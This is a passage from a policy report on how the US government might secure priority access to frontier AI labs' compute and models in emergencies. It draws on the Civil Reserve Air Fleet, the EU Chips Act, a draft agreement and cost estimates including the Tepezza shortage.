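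In October 2021 the federal government published a plan to make the arrangement permanent. *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, drew on the consortium's experience and public comments. It proposed a reserve of computing from several sectors that the government could activate quickly in a national crisis. Between crises, a small staff would sign up providers, maintain the agreements and run exercises.

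Congress does not appear to have funded the proposal, and no standing reserve followed. The National AI Research Resource preserves part of the idea, but it is a service for normal times. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies and other operators for priority access to computing in a national emergency. This is closer to the air fleet than to the consortium, because the companies would owe the capacity under contract.

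### A reserve that failed

Paying for capacity does not guarantee that it will work. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services chose Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland drug company, to keep a Baltimore factory ready for a pandemic, and the government contributed about $163 million. The factory was supposed to be able to make 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months of receiving the virus strain.

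When COVID-19 arrived, the government placed an order worth about $628 million, mostly to reserve space at Emergent's plants for new vaccines. Emergent's Baltimore factory began making the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. An official had warned in June 2020 that the factory did not have enough trained staff.

In March 2021 it emerged that the factory had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Federal inspectors found poor cleaning and badly trained workers, and production stopped for more than three months. A congressional investigation later concluded that Emergent's failures had caused the loss of enough vaccine ingredient for almost 400 million doses. The government and Emergent ended the contract in November 2021.

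The failure did less damage to the US vaccination campaign than you might expect from these numbers, because the government had backed several suppliers, and Pfizer and Moderna were making large quantities of other vaccines elsewhere. If Emergent had been the only supplier, the same mistakes would have been a national disaster.

Emergent had a building, equipment and a contract, but little experience making vaccines at that scale. The airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet carry the military's passengers and cargo every day, on the same kinds of planes they would use in a war. This difference in experience probably matters more than how the government paid. A lab that reserved 5,000 accelerators for the government but never ran a government job on them would be more like Emergent, whatever fee it received.

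### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The air fleet has three advantages that a computing reserve might lack: planes are largely interchangeable, crews already know the work, and planners can estimate how many planes they will need.

Even planes are only partly interchangeable. Airliners differ in size, which caused the pallet problems in 1990, and not every airline could carry explosives. Still, if United cannot provide a Boeing 777, another airline can usually provide an adequate substitute. Compute is also somewhat interchangeable, because several cloud companies rent out the same Nvidia chips, but much less so for classified work or for software tuned to one company's chips.

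A single lab's model has hardly any substitutes. Agencies can replace it with another lab's model for simple jobs such as summarizing documents, but for demanding work they have to retest prompts, software and safeguards. The Pentagon took about seven months to move off Claude. In the air reserve, 28 other airlines could fill in for one that dropped out, but a reserve that depends on one lab has no backup if the lab's service fails or the lab refuses a use.

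Cloud engineers run large data centers every day, much as airline crews keep flying, so most of them would not need new skills in an emergency. The government is more likely to lack the staff to use the accelerators it gets priority on. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* argues that the government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and typically takes months to hire more. It proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have security clearances, and contracts that agencies can activate at short notice.

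The air fleet's contract covers crews along with planes. A contract for a frontier model that left out the lab's engineers would lack something comparable, because they know the model best. The government may not need them for ordinary requests, but it probably would need them to investigate an unexpected refusal or adapt the model to a new task.

The comparison with compute is weakest on demand. The Pentagon knows roughly how many troops and tons of cargo its war plans involve and how much a plane can carry, and a classified study every five years converts these into a fleet requirement. In 2024 the fleet needed at least 256 "wide-body equivalents," a measure that counts large and small aircraft on one scale. No comparable public figure exists for compute.

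It would be difficult to estimate how much compute the government would need in an emergency. The number of accelerator-hours needed to find flaws in a power company's software depends on the model, how long it works on each problem and how many flaws there are. A new model might need a tenth of the compute for the same job, or agencies might find ten times as many uses for it. Planners could get a rough figure by running exercises and measuring use, as the Space Force is trying to do with satellite tracking. They would have to repeat the exercises far more often than every five years, and for a single lab's model they might have to start again with each major release.

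Airlines have also been lucky in the timing of government call-ups. In 2003 and 2021 they had spare planes because fewer people were flying. In a major cyberattack, private companies could need the same AI models at the same time as the government. If the reserve's peacetime fee assumed that some capacity is usually idle, a call-up would then cost customers much more than the fee reflected.

An airline needs a day or more to bring a plane and crew to a military airfield, and the plane may be away for weeks. By contrast, once the software and data are in place, a cloud company can switch a chip to government work in minutes and switch it back when the job ends. The government could therefore activate a computing reserve in small pieces and for short periods, such as overnight, when commercial demand is lower.

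Because the Space Force has signed six companies for one kind of tracking, it can lose one and continue the work. The government could do the same with frontier models by signing several labs and regularly running the same tasks on each. It would have to pay for testing and security on every system, including those it might never use.

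## Attaching a priority right to security support

Under a reserve agreement, the government would give a lab money or security support every year. A budget official could reasonably ask why it should, since the president can already put a defense order at the front of the lab's queue under Title I. Because theft of the weights would harm the public, the government could instead help protect the lab without conditions and issue a rated order if a war came.

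That argument works well for the simplest claim, which is faster service from a model the lab already sells on its usual terms. It works less well if the government also wants preparation before a crisis, or something the lab does not sell.

### What the government would be buying

A reserve agreement would save time because the lab would clear staff, accredit a site, copy data and test prompts in advance. Title I is slow because of these steps, not because of the law. In some emergencies an agency can require an answer to a rated order within hours, but Anthropic's facility clearance alone took 18 months. If a lab has not done this work beforehand, no priority rating can make up the time.

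An agreement would also settle the terms while neither side was under pressure. The price rule for rated orders depends on comparable sales, which may not exist for a new model, and no court has decided whether the president can override a lab's usage policy. The lab would benefit too, because an agreement could cap the total ordered, whereas under Title I the lab could fill one rated order and receive another right after.

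Officials could use Title I for exercises because it does not require an emergency, but a series of separate orders would be a clumsy way to keep software, staff and contacts up to date.

The two rights also differ if the Act lapses, as it could on December 11. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's analysis of the 2025 lapse, concluded that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones until Congress renewed the Act, but could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already carried a rating. A rated framework contract signed before December 11 might therefore keep working through a lapse. An ordinary contract does not depend on the Act. This advantage would shrink if Congress passed H.R. 7688, which the Congressional Research Service says would extend the Act by five years.

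A lab can also agree to provide things that Title I might not cover, such as use of an unreleased model, retraining, capacity in foreign data centers or a team of engineers on call.

If the lab broke its contract with the government, a court would normally award money, probably long after the crisis. Section 707 also wouldn't protect a lab that dropped its customers only to fulfill a contract, because it covers compliance with rules, regulations and orders under the Act. The lab would therefore want the government to issue a rated order at activation, on the terms they had already agreed. The order would let the government compel service and give the lab a defense against its customers. In case the Act lapses, the lab could also provide for activation in its customers' contracts.

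### Europe's version

The closest precedent for attaching a priority claim to public support is the EU Chips Act, a 2023 law meant to bring more semiconductor manufacturing to Europe. It gives certain new chip factories a special status that speeds up permits and strengthens the case for national subsidies. In exchange, Article 26 lets the European Commission make those factories accept priority-rated orders for chips that critical sectors need in a crisis. The Commission can also impose such orders on other chip companies that agreed to this possibility when they took public money. STMicroelectronics committed to carrying out such orders during a shortage when the Commission approved €2 billion of Italian aid for its plant in Sicily in 2024.

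The Commission can use this power only after EU governments activate a "crisis stage" by a vote in the Council. It must then hear the company, which can object that it lacks the capacity or that the order would be an unreasonable burden. The price must be fair and reasonable. A company that complies is not liable under member states' law for contracts it has to break. If it refuses, it risks daily penalties tied to its turnover.

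The Council appears never to have activated the crisis stage, so Article 26 remains untested. It could have done so in autumn 2025, when China blocked exports from the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese plant and European carmakers ran short of parts. Priority orders would probably have done little, because Nexperia packaged most of its chips in China. The Commission planned to propose a revised law, informally called Chips Act 2.0, in 2026, so a company taking aid now cannot assume that the duty will stay the same.

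Article 26 also requires a chip company in the EU to tell the Commission if a foreign government gives it a priority order. If the EU adopted a similar rule for compute, an American lab with European data centers might have to tell the Commission when the US government activates its priority right.

An advantage of the EU's approach is that a company knows about the duty before it takes the money. But a vote among 27 governments would be too slow to respond to a cyberattack, and a chip factory can usually describe what it sells much more precisely than an AI lab can.

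### American offers that come close

No American program appears to offer AI labs security support in exchange for government priority over their compute or models. Fist's proposal for Special Compute Zones on rebuilding.tech comes close in structure. Each zone would host data centers drawing at least 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Fist cites the 2009 smart grid grants and the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes the US semiconductor industry, as precedents for attaching security conditions to federal money. But he does not ask for government priority over the labs' compute or models. He mentions priority access to frontier models once, as a benefit to American firms if the data centers were in the US.

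The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), released in July, recommends both priority access to computing and security support for AI developers, but does not link them. The call for priority access appears under military adoption. Under the next topic, the plan recommends that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies help AI developers protect themselves from hackers and insiders. A lab could accept that help without promising the government any computing capacity.

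The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, concerns safety controls. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of these gives the government priority use, and Mascellino mentions no security support for the companies. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. It could still make it easier to exchange security support for priority use later, since an outside auditor might also check whether a lab had met the conditions of its support.

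The Army is offering land to data center developers in return for an emergency duty, but the duty is to supply electricity rather than compute. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it chose two companies to negotiate leases for commercial data centers, on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In November it offered land at nine bases. Wilkins's *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (2026) quotes a condition that the Army will not consider a data center without its own power generation. Developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026).

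It is too early to know how many developers will accept that condition, but the Army could ask for computing in the same way. The law on military leases lets a tenant pay partly in services related to its activities on the land, which could plausibly include reserved accelerator-hours. But most tenants would be data center owners, so such a lease would not by itself secure a lab's model.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank on technology and security, has promoted the nearest American equivalent. Under its Strategic Compute Reserve, modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the government would negotiate access to commercial data centers in advance. The sites would get their security measures and certification in peacetime so they could switch to classified work in a war.

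In May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged congressional leaders to provide the government with its own "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical operators. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He also cited Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because they already had a suitable supercomputer. He did not offer the government a claim on OpenAI's own capacity.

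This arrangement would suit OpenAI, which could supply models for the government's machines without displacing its own customers. It would also give the government more control than a claim on private machines. But chips, unlike oil, age quickly, and Lehane acknowledged that strategic compute must be "refreshable", which means the government would have to replace it every few years. With a claim on commercial data centers, the government could use hardware that private investors pay to replace.

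### Which kind of agreement

Under an ordinary procurement contract, the government buys reserved capacity as a service. It can require exercises, reports and surge capacity if it pays for them, and standard clauses let it audit the contractor and cancel for its convenience. The usual disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working during a dispute. But procurement contracts mainly provide money, and much of the security support a lab needs is staff and intelligence.

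An other transaction agreement is a contract that Congress has exempted from most procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate almost every clause. The Pentagon uses these agreements mostly for prototypes, and its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was one of them. This form could suit a first trial in which the Pentagon helps secure a site and the lab tests an emergency surge there. A permanent reserve would need a follow-on production agreement. The Pentagon can award one without a new competition if it awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeded.

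Section 302, one of several options in Title III, allows loans on whatever terms "the President deems necessary", which could include a promise of capacity. However, the government may lend only where private sources will not do so on reasonable terms. A lab that raises billions of dollars from investors would struggle to meet that test, except perhaps for security measures that investors refuse to finance.

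Section 303 may be more useful. It allows purchase commitments of up to ten years, with payment in advance, though officials would have to argue that computing qualifies as an "industrial resource or a critical technology item". President Trump used this section for grid equipment in April 2026, in one of the determinations Sofi describes. Section 303 also lets the government install its own equipment in private industrial facilities. For example, the government could put 5,000 of its own accelerators in a lab's secured building. It would not need priority over those chips, but the lab would have to agree to run its model on them. Congress would have to fund all of this, and the government would have to stop making new Title III deals if the Act lapsed.

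A grant condition would be closest to the European approach. Congress could create a fund for lab security and require recipients to accept priority orders. The government's main remedy would be to stop paying or demand its money back, as it can under the CHIPS and Science Act if a recipient expands in certain ways in China. A lab with billions in revenue might rather repay a security grant than serve a use it opposed. Federal law also requires a procurement contract when an agreement's main purpose is to obtain something for the government's direct benefit, so the grant's main purpose would have to be protecting the lab, with the priority claim as a secondary condition.

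For a first deal, the most practical option looks like an other transaction agreement, with the government issuing a rated order when it activates the priority right. The agreement would allow unusual terms on use and disputes, and the rating would let the government compel performance, which a contract alone would not.

### A draft set of terms

Suppose the hypothetical lab with 100,000 accelerators accepts a government red team, background screening for its staff and a contribution toward a secured site. In return, it might sign something like this:

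| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An armed attack on the US or its forces, a declared public health emergency, or a cyberattack that disables critical infrastructure |
| Who activates | The secretary of defense, health or homeland security, in a signed notice naming the event and the work |
| Quantity | Up to 5,000 accelerators, or model use that needs the same capacity |
| Notice | 500 accelerators within 4 hours and the rest within 24 |
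| Duration | 14 days, renewable, up to 60 days in any year |
| Price | The average comparable commercial rate over the previous 90 days, plus documented interruption costs |
| Permitted uses | Uses on an attached list, to which both sides must agree any addition |
| Usage policy | The lab's national security policy, which it may change with 90 days' notice but not during an activation |
| Model changes | No duty to retrain the model or hand over weights |
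| Disputes | The lab serves listed uses while a standing arbitrator decides within 72 hours |
| Audit | The lab records capacity and hours, and an auditor with a security clearance checks them |
| Expiry | Three years, with 12 months' notice if either side leaves early |

**Trigger and activation.** The draft names the events that can activate the agreement, and the notice must specify what work needs the lab's capacity. A declared national emergency would be too weak a trigger by itself, because presidents renew some declarations for decades. Limiting activation to war would exclude most cyberattacks. Getting a cabinet secretary's signature might take an hour or two, but requiring it would prevent lower officials from activating the agreement to solve an ordinary shortage.

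Recent military use gives a rough sense of the quantity needed. SCSP reports that during Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, use of the Maven system peaked at 20 billion tokens a day, about 45 times its earlier level. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The peak works out to roughly 230,000 tokens a second. If one accelerator handles 500 a second, which is only a plausible assumption, the peak needed about 460 accelerators, less than a tenth of the draft cap.

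A future war could require far more compute, particularly if agencies run many AI agents that each work on a problem for hours. SCSP expects a war with China to require much more than the Pentagon now plans for. The parties should also specify the chip, because 5,000 accelerators from 2029 will do much more work than 5,000 from 2026. Otherwise the government's claim would grow with each hardware upgrade without anyone renegotiating it.

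**Notice and duration.** The first 500 accelerators could come from experiments that the lab can stop immediately. The longer deadline for the rest gives engineers time to save checkpoints and move customers. A full 14-day activation would use 1.68 million accelerator-hours. Sixty days would use 7.2 million, less than 1 percent of the lab's yearly capacity, though the interruption could be much more noticeable than that percentage suggests. If the government still needed the machines after 60 days, it would have to negotiate an extension or rely on Title I.

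At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, a 14-day activation would cost about $5 million, not counting interruption costs. The agency needs access to that money on the first day. Rehearsing the technical work every year would make little sense if the agency then had to wait for Congress to approve the funds. In this draft, the security support replaces an annual fee, so the lab has to estimate what that support is worth. It would probably value a site the government pays for more than advice it could buy from a private security firm.

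The list of permitted uses might include intelligence analysis, repairing software flaws, logistics and vaccine research. Any use that both sides know will be contentious, such as targeting, needs an explicit yes or no. The lab can still change its usage policy as models become more capable, but it cannot tighten the policy during a war. If a planned change would make the reserve useless, the government has 90 days to find another supplier. Exercises would show whether the model still refuses work that the policy allows.

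The ordinary procedure for contract claims can take months, so it could not settle a disagreement during a 14-day activation. Under the draft, the lab must keep providing listed uses during a dispute over price or quantity, but it can refuse an unlisted use until the arbitrator rules. Agencies seldom accept binding arbitration, so the lab may have to settle for a fast review by a senior official outside the agency using the model. The auditor would compare the lab's records with the government's bill without reading classified prompts.

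An agreement that expires after three years covers several generations of models, so it is hard for a lab to predict what it will be selling by the end. But a shorter agreement might not justify the cost of a secured site. The notice period for termination also prevents a sudden loss of security support, which could leave the weights exposed just after the lab and the government had fallen out.

### When security helps in a crisis

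Security support could prepare a lab for emergency work as well as protect its weights. Screened staff, isolated networks and controlled deliveries make theft harder, and a site needs similar measures before it can handle classified data. A lab can guard its weights well and still lack the government's formal approval, but one that had already put most of these measures in place could probably get approval faster after an attack than a lab starting from an ordinary data center.

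Companies are already selling the conversion of commercial AI computing to classified use. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips, and Leidos, a defense contractor, have announced classified computing for spy agencies and the Pentagon. According to The Next Web (2026), it is the same technology that CoreWeave rents to commercial labs, rebuilt to meet the rules for classified work. Leidos handles accreditation and secure architecture, which a commercial cloud company cannot provide alone and which would be the hardest parts to improvise during a war.

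Security support also helps keep the priority right usable. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on defending AI infrastructure, calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority because interruptions at data centers could endanger vital national functions. An enemy that expected the US to rely on a particular site could try to disable it first, leaving the government with a valid claim on machines that did not work. The agreement should therefore cover a backup site as well.

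Some of the preparation may happen without a bargain. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon made deals with several technology companies to put their AI on classified networks, which the Pentagon said would "prevent AI vendor lock". If several models already run there, the government has less need to bargain for a priority right over any one of them, though it could still lack the compute to use them all.

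### When a lab turns down the help

Attaching a priority claim to security support could also make labs less secure. Suppose four frontier labs have models of similar ability, and all four would accept unconditional support, but one would refuse it if the government added a priority claim. Adding the claim would get the government better emergency terms with three labs but leave the fourth easier to steal from. A foreign intelligence service could then target that lab and steal a model almost as good as the others.

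The trade is worse than it appears because the government already had priority authority under Title I. It gained only the difference between a negotiated claim and a rated order from the three labs that signed, and it lost the whole benefit of protecting the fourth.

We can only guess how many labs would refuse. Dario Amodei's concerns about unchecked government use of AI, which Grantham-Philips reported during the Pentagon's ultimatum, suggest that Anthropic would study such a clause closely. The industry has also resisted milder measures. The consultancy EY says the administration shelved an earlier draft of its June order on AI after White House officials and industry raised concerns about innovation. But in May several developers voluntarily agreed to give the Commerce Department access to models before release, so labs do accept some commitments, at least when these take up little of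 their capacity.

A lab that refuses security support is still subject to Title I. If the agreement limits the government to 5,000 accelerators for 60 days, signing could be safer for the lab than letting officials decide how much to take in a crisis. But the lab would have to trust the limit, and a contracting officer probably cannot waive the president's statutory powers. The agreement could require the government to pay, say, three times the normal price for anything it took above the limit. That would not stop a determined president, but it would give the lab compensation that Title I does not promise.

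The government could also offer every frontier lab the cheaper help (threat intelligence, staff screening and red-team visits) without any claim on the lab's capacity. It would require the priority right only in return for major benefits such as a secured site, public land or power plant financing. A lab that took only the free help would be harder to steal from, and the government could still use Title I if it needed that lab in an emergency.

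## What an activation would cost the lab and its customers

A lab deciding whether to trade a priority right for a secured site needs a rough idea of what the right could cost. The direct cost of one activation is:

**displaced accelerators × hours × (value in the displaced use − price the government pays)**

The lab also has to pay the yearly cost of staying ready, whether or not an activation ever comes. The terms mean the following:

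- **Displaced accelerators** are chips that would otherwise have been doing other work. An order for 20,000 accelerators at a site with 10,000 idle displaces only 10,000.
- **Hours** are the time the government keeps the chips, including the time engineers spend moving software on and off.
- **Value in the displaced use** is what the lab would have gained from an accelerator-hour, whether from customers or from its own research.
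- **Price** is what the government pays per accelerator-hour. If the government orders from the lab's cloud company instead, the lab receives nothing but presumably stops paying rent for the machines it loses, so the rent it saves takes the place of the price.
- **Readiness** covers engineers on call, exercises, audits and upkeep of the government's software.

Suppose, for illustration, that the government takes 100,000 busy accelerators for 30 days (720 hours), and each accelerator-hour is worth $1.50 more to the lab than the government pays. The lab gives up 72 million accelerator-hours and loses $108 million. If the chance of such an activation is 5 percent a year, the expected cost is $5.4 million a year, not counting the cost of staying ready for one.

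The military has activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet three times in about 75 years, an average rate of 4 percent a year, though all three activations came in 1990 or later. The latest took only about 4 percent of the fleet, so a 5 percent annual chance is probably too high for an activation that takes over a lab's whole site.

### What an hour is worth

Rental prices are the best public guide to the value of an accelerator-hour. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) put the rate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in April 2026, up 48 percent in 60 days. By November, SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to AI labs, was asking $10 to $12 an hour for small Blackwell clusters, down from $15 or more, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on press reports. The April and November figures may not be for the same chips or contracts.

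Older chips are cheaper, but their reported prices vary. The H100 cost $2.74 an hour in deals in mid-October, whereas the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the newer H200, Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 and a SpaceX asking price of about $5.

The table keeps the 72 million accelerator-hours and replaces the $1.50 gap with gaps based on these prices.

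| Basis for the gap | Value per hour | Government price | Gap | Cost of activation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustrative figure | – | – | $1.50 | $108 million |
| H100: advertised rate against actual deals | $3.53 | $2.74 | $0.79 | $57 million |
| H200: market rate against SpaceX's asking price | $6.53 | $5.00 | $1.53 | $110 million |
| Blackwell: November rate against a price fixed in April | $11.00 | $4.08 | $6.92 | $498 million |
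| Blackwell: model answers sold at twice the rent (assumed) | $22.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 | $792 million |

The estimated cost is most sensitive to the gap between what a chip-hour is worth and what the government pays for it. Because the gap is small compared with either number, a modest error in either one changes it a lot. If a chip-hour is worth $12.50 and the government pays $11, raising the value by 10 percent increases the gap, and therefore the cost, by 83 percent. A 10 percent error in the number of chips or hours changes the cost by only 10 percent.

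The last row is probably closest to a lab's real position, because a lab sells model output rather than chip time. No lab publishes its revenue per accelerator-hour, so the doubling is a guess.

The cost also depends on how many chips are idle, which can change within months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported "a run on GPUs" in April, with one-year H100 rents up 40 percent. A lab that lost machines then would have struggled to rent others. By December, some AI startups were quietly trying to offload capacity, according to chip brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Parekh also reports that Anthropic does not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. An activation in December would therefore have cost less than the same activation in April, unless the emergency itself caused a rush for chips.

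*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The illustrative $108 million is about 3.5 percent of one month's payment.

### When the bargain pays for the lab

There seems to be no widely accepted public estimate of what it costs to protect model weights from the best state-backed hackers, but a lab can still work out how much the security support would have to be worth.

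Staying ready for an activation might cost the lab about $7.6 million a year, assuming ten engineers at $500,000 each and a two-day exercise on 5,000 accelerators that would otherwise earn $11 an hour each. The expected cost of an activation adds $5.4 million, for a total of $13 million a year. A secured site that would have cost the lab $200 million and lasts ten years is worth about $20 million a year, ignoring interest, so the lab would gain about $7 million a year overall.

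The lab would not benefit from the bargain if its accelerator-hours were worth twice their rent. The expected cost of an activation would then be almost $40 million a year, and the lab would benefit only if the yearly chance of an activation were below about 1.6 percent. With the $1.50 gap, it would benefit at any yearly chance up to about 11 percent.

The draft agreement for 5,000 accelerators is much safer for the lab. A full 14-day activation at the $1.50 gap would cost $2.5 million, or about $126,000 a year at a 5 percent chance. Even at the $11 gap, the expected cost is under $1 million a year. Nearly all of the cost is for readiness, so the fee or support should depend mainly on the preparation the government wants. These estimates assume the lab uses the reserved chips for interruptible work. If 5,000 Blackwell chips instead sat idle all year, the cost at $11 an hour would be $482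 million.

Cheaper kinds of help, such as threat briefings and occasional red-team visits, look like a poor trade for a priority right. They might be worth only a few million dollars a year to a large lab, less than it would spend on readiness.

A lab could also value the support by how much it reduces the expected loss from theft. If losing its weights would cost the lab $500 million, cutting the yearly chance of theft by four percentage points would be worth $20 million a year.

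### The Tepezza case

These estimates are hard to check against experience. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, the 2025 report that is the source of the 2.5 million figure for priority ratings, quotes emergency management officials as saying that agencies cannot tell whether a company had to move unrated orders to fill a rated one. The best-measured case comes from the financial reports of a displaced customer.

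Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, the only drug US regulators had approved for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can threaten sight. Its contractor Catalent filled the vials. In December 2020, Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, used the Defense Production Act to put COVID-19 vaccines first at Catalent, which canceled production slots it had guaranteed to Horizon. On December 17, Horizon announced a shortage of Tepezza and stopped new patients from starting the drug. It also postponed two clinical trials (Horizon Therapeutics, 2020).

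| Quarter | Tepezza net sales |
|---|---:|
| July–September 2020 | about $287 million |
| October–December 2020 | $343.7 million |
| January–March 2021 | $2.1 million |
| April–June 2021 | $453.3 million |
| July–September 2021 | about $615 million |
| October–December 2021 | $589.6 million |

Even the $2.1 million was an accounting adjustment for 2020, so Horizon sold essentially no Tepezza in the first quarter of 2021. If sales had risen steadily from the last quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2021, it would have sold about $400 million worth in the first quarter. Horizon Therapeutics reported going from a net profit of $190.6 million to a net loss of $123.4 million, although it also completed a large acquisition that quarter.

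Supply resumed in April, after regulators approved a process that produced more vials in each manufacturing slot. Sales then recovered quickly and reached $1.66 billion for the year, double the 2020 total (Horizon Therapeutics, 2022). The company had forecast at least $1.275 billion, at a time when it already expected the shortage to last through March (Horizon Therapeutics, 2021).

Patients could not make up the lost time as easily. About 2,000 people who had been taking Tepezza may have gone without it for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. Becker's Hospital Review, citing NPR, reported that vaccine orders under the Act also caused shortages of other drugs.

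Horizon is more like a lab's customer, or a lab that rents its machines, while Catalent is the closer match for a company that receives a rated order. Horizon's quick recovery is also a somewhat optimistic guide to AI. Its patients had no approved alternative and many of them waited, and Tepezza was a new drug whose sales were already growing fast. Many of a lab's customers could move to a rival's model within weeks. But a lab can restart service within hours of getting its chips back, without waiting for a regulator.

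To avoid a repeat, Horizon Therapeutics planned to add a second manufacturer by the end of 2021 and bought a plant in Ireland in July, the company reported. A lab's customers might respond to an activation similarly, by paying for a second model and permanently sending it some of their work.

### Losses outside the formula

A software company might pay a lab $20,000 a month for a model that handles all its customer support. If the model stops, the formula counts at most the lab's lost $20,000, but the software company could lose far more. The Act protects a company from damages for obeying a rated order, so the software company would probably have to absorb the loss.

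The April compute shortage was a mild preview of these costs. Tunguz linked it to outages at Anthropic and canceled products at OpenAI. Yet SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had nearly tripled in about a quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. Customers evidently tolerate some interruptions when demand is strong and rivals are also short of capacity. They might be less patient with a 30-day outage at only one lab.

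**Delayed training.** Taking chips from training avoids disrupting customers but can delay the next model. Anthropic's revenue growth in early 2026 suggests how expensive a delay could be. If that growth had started a month later, Anthropic would have collected about $1.1 billion less over the quarter, roughly ten times the $108 million in the example. This is close to a worst case, because new models did not cause all of the growth and losing some chips for a month does not always delay a release by a month. The delay would also matter less if the government took chips from rival labs at the same time.

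A lab with $25 billion in yearly revenue would lose $250 million a year if an activation damaged customers' trust enough to drive away 1 percent of its business permanently. Foreign customers seem the most likely to leave, because they would lose service because of another country's emergency.

**Investors.** Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply* reported that Horizon's shares fell as much as 10 percent on the day it announced the shortage. The company was worth $15 billion, so it had lost about $1.5 billion in value at the day's low, nearly four times the sales it probably lost in the following quarter. One day's trading is weak evidence of lasting damage. But Anthropic is now a listed company, and investors who do not know how long an activation will last could easily overreact.

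Cloud companies often borrow against their customers' contracts, and a government priority right makes those contracts less certain. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7 percent on most of its debt because its customers have strong credit ratings, while buyers of its newer, plain bonds want 15 to 16 percent. That difference reflects general doubts about AI, and no lender appears to have publicly priced a priority right. If such a right added half a percentage point to the interest on $1 billion of debt, the borrower would pay an extra $5 million a year. That is almost as much as the expected cost of the illustrative activation, and the borrower would pay it even if no activation occurred.

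A well-drafted agreement could reassure lenders by requiring the government to pay at least the displaced customer's rate into the account that services the debt. Lenders might prefer a capped agreement to the risk of an uncapped order under Title I.

### Ways to cut the cost

A cap does the most to hold down the cost, because it limits both the direct bill and the harder-to-measure losses. A claim on 5 percent of a lab's accelerators is unlikely to cause a long outage or delay a major model. The government would have to use Title I for anything beyond the cap.

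Taking chips from training before inference protects customers, whose losses the lab does not pay for, but sets back the lab's research. The lab could limit the harm to its research by pausing small experiments first and leaving its main training run alone. It could also move customers to a smaller model that uses fewer chips per answer. Horizon similarly got more vials out of each manufacturing slot, although its customers still got the full product.

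The government could remove the lab's direct loss by paying a 14 percent premium, enough to cover the $1.50 gap on an $11 price. Taxpayers would then pay the extra $108 million, which would at least give officials a reason not to activate the agreement for convenience. The lab can't charge more for rated orders than for comparable sales, but if it also sold commercial customers capacity at a few hours' notice for a higher price, it could charge the government the same.

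The draft agreement's price is an average over the previous 90 days. This would be much safer for the lab than a price fixed months earlier, which leads to the $498 million cost in the table, but it would still lag in a rising market. If Blackwell rents had been flat for a month before the 60-day climb that Tunguz describes, the average would have been about $3.20 when the market rate was $4.08, and the lab would have lost about $63 million over 72 million accelerator-hours. A one-week average would lag less, but a sudden crisis could then make the price jump just as the government started buying.

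A lab could sell two grades of service, a cheaper one that it may interrupt during an activation and a more expensive one that it would interrupt last. Customers know better than the lab which of their tasks can wait, so hospitals would probably pay for the more expensive grade and companies processing old documents would not. The lab could also stop taking new customers before cutting off existing ones, as Horizon did with patients. Horizon gave about two weeks' warning, but an activation with four hours' notice allows much less, so the lab would have to explain the order of cuts when customers sign up. If the government's work is secret, the lab may be able to tell customers only that capacity has fallen.

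Spreading an order across several labs can cost less than taking one lab's whole site, because it uses more idle accelerators. Suppose five labs each have 100,000 accelerators, of which 10,000 are idle. Taking one lab's whole site for 30 days displaces 90,000 accelerators and costs $97 million at the $1.50 hourly gap. Taking 20,000 from each lab for the same period displaces 50,000 in total and costs $54 million. Each lab loses 10,000 of its 90,000 busy accelerators, or about 11 percent, and none falls behind the other four.

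However, five labs would have to stay ready instead of one. At $7.6 million each, that adds about $30 million a year, while the saving on displacement is only about $2 million a year at a 5 percent chance of activation. The government might still want five labs to have backups, but it should expect to pay more for them. The claim can also be spread only for compute, or for tasks that several models can do. If an agency needs one particular model, the lab that makes it and that lab's customers bear the whole cost.

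## Independence and the limits on misuse

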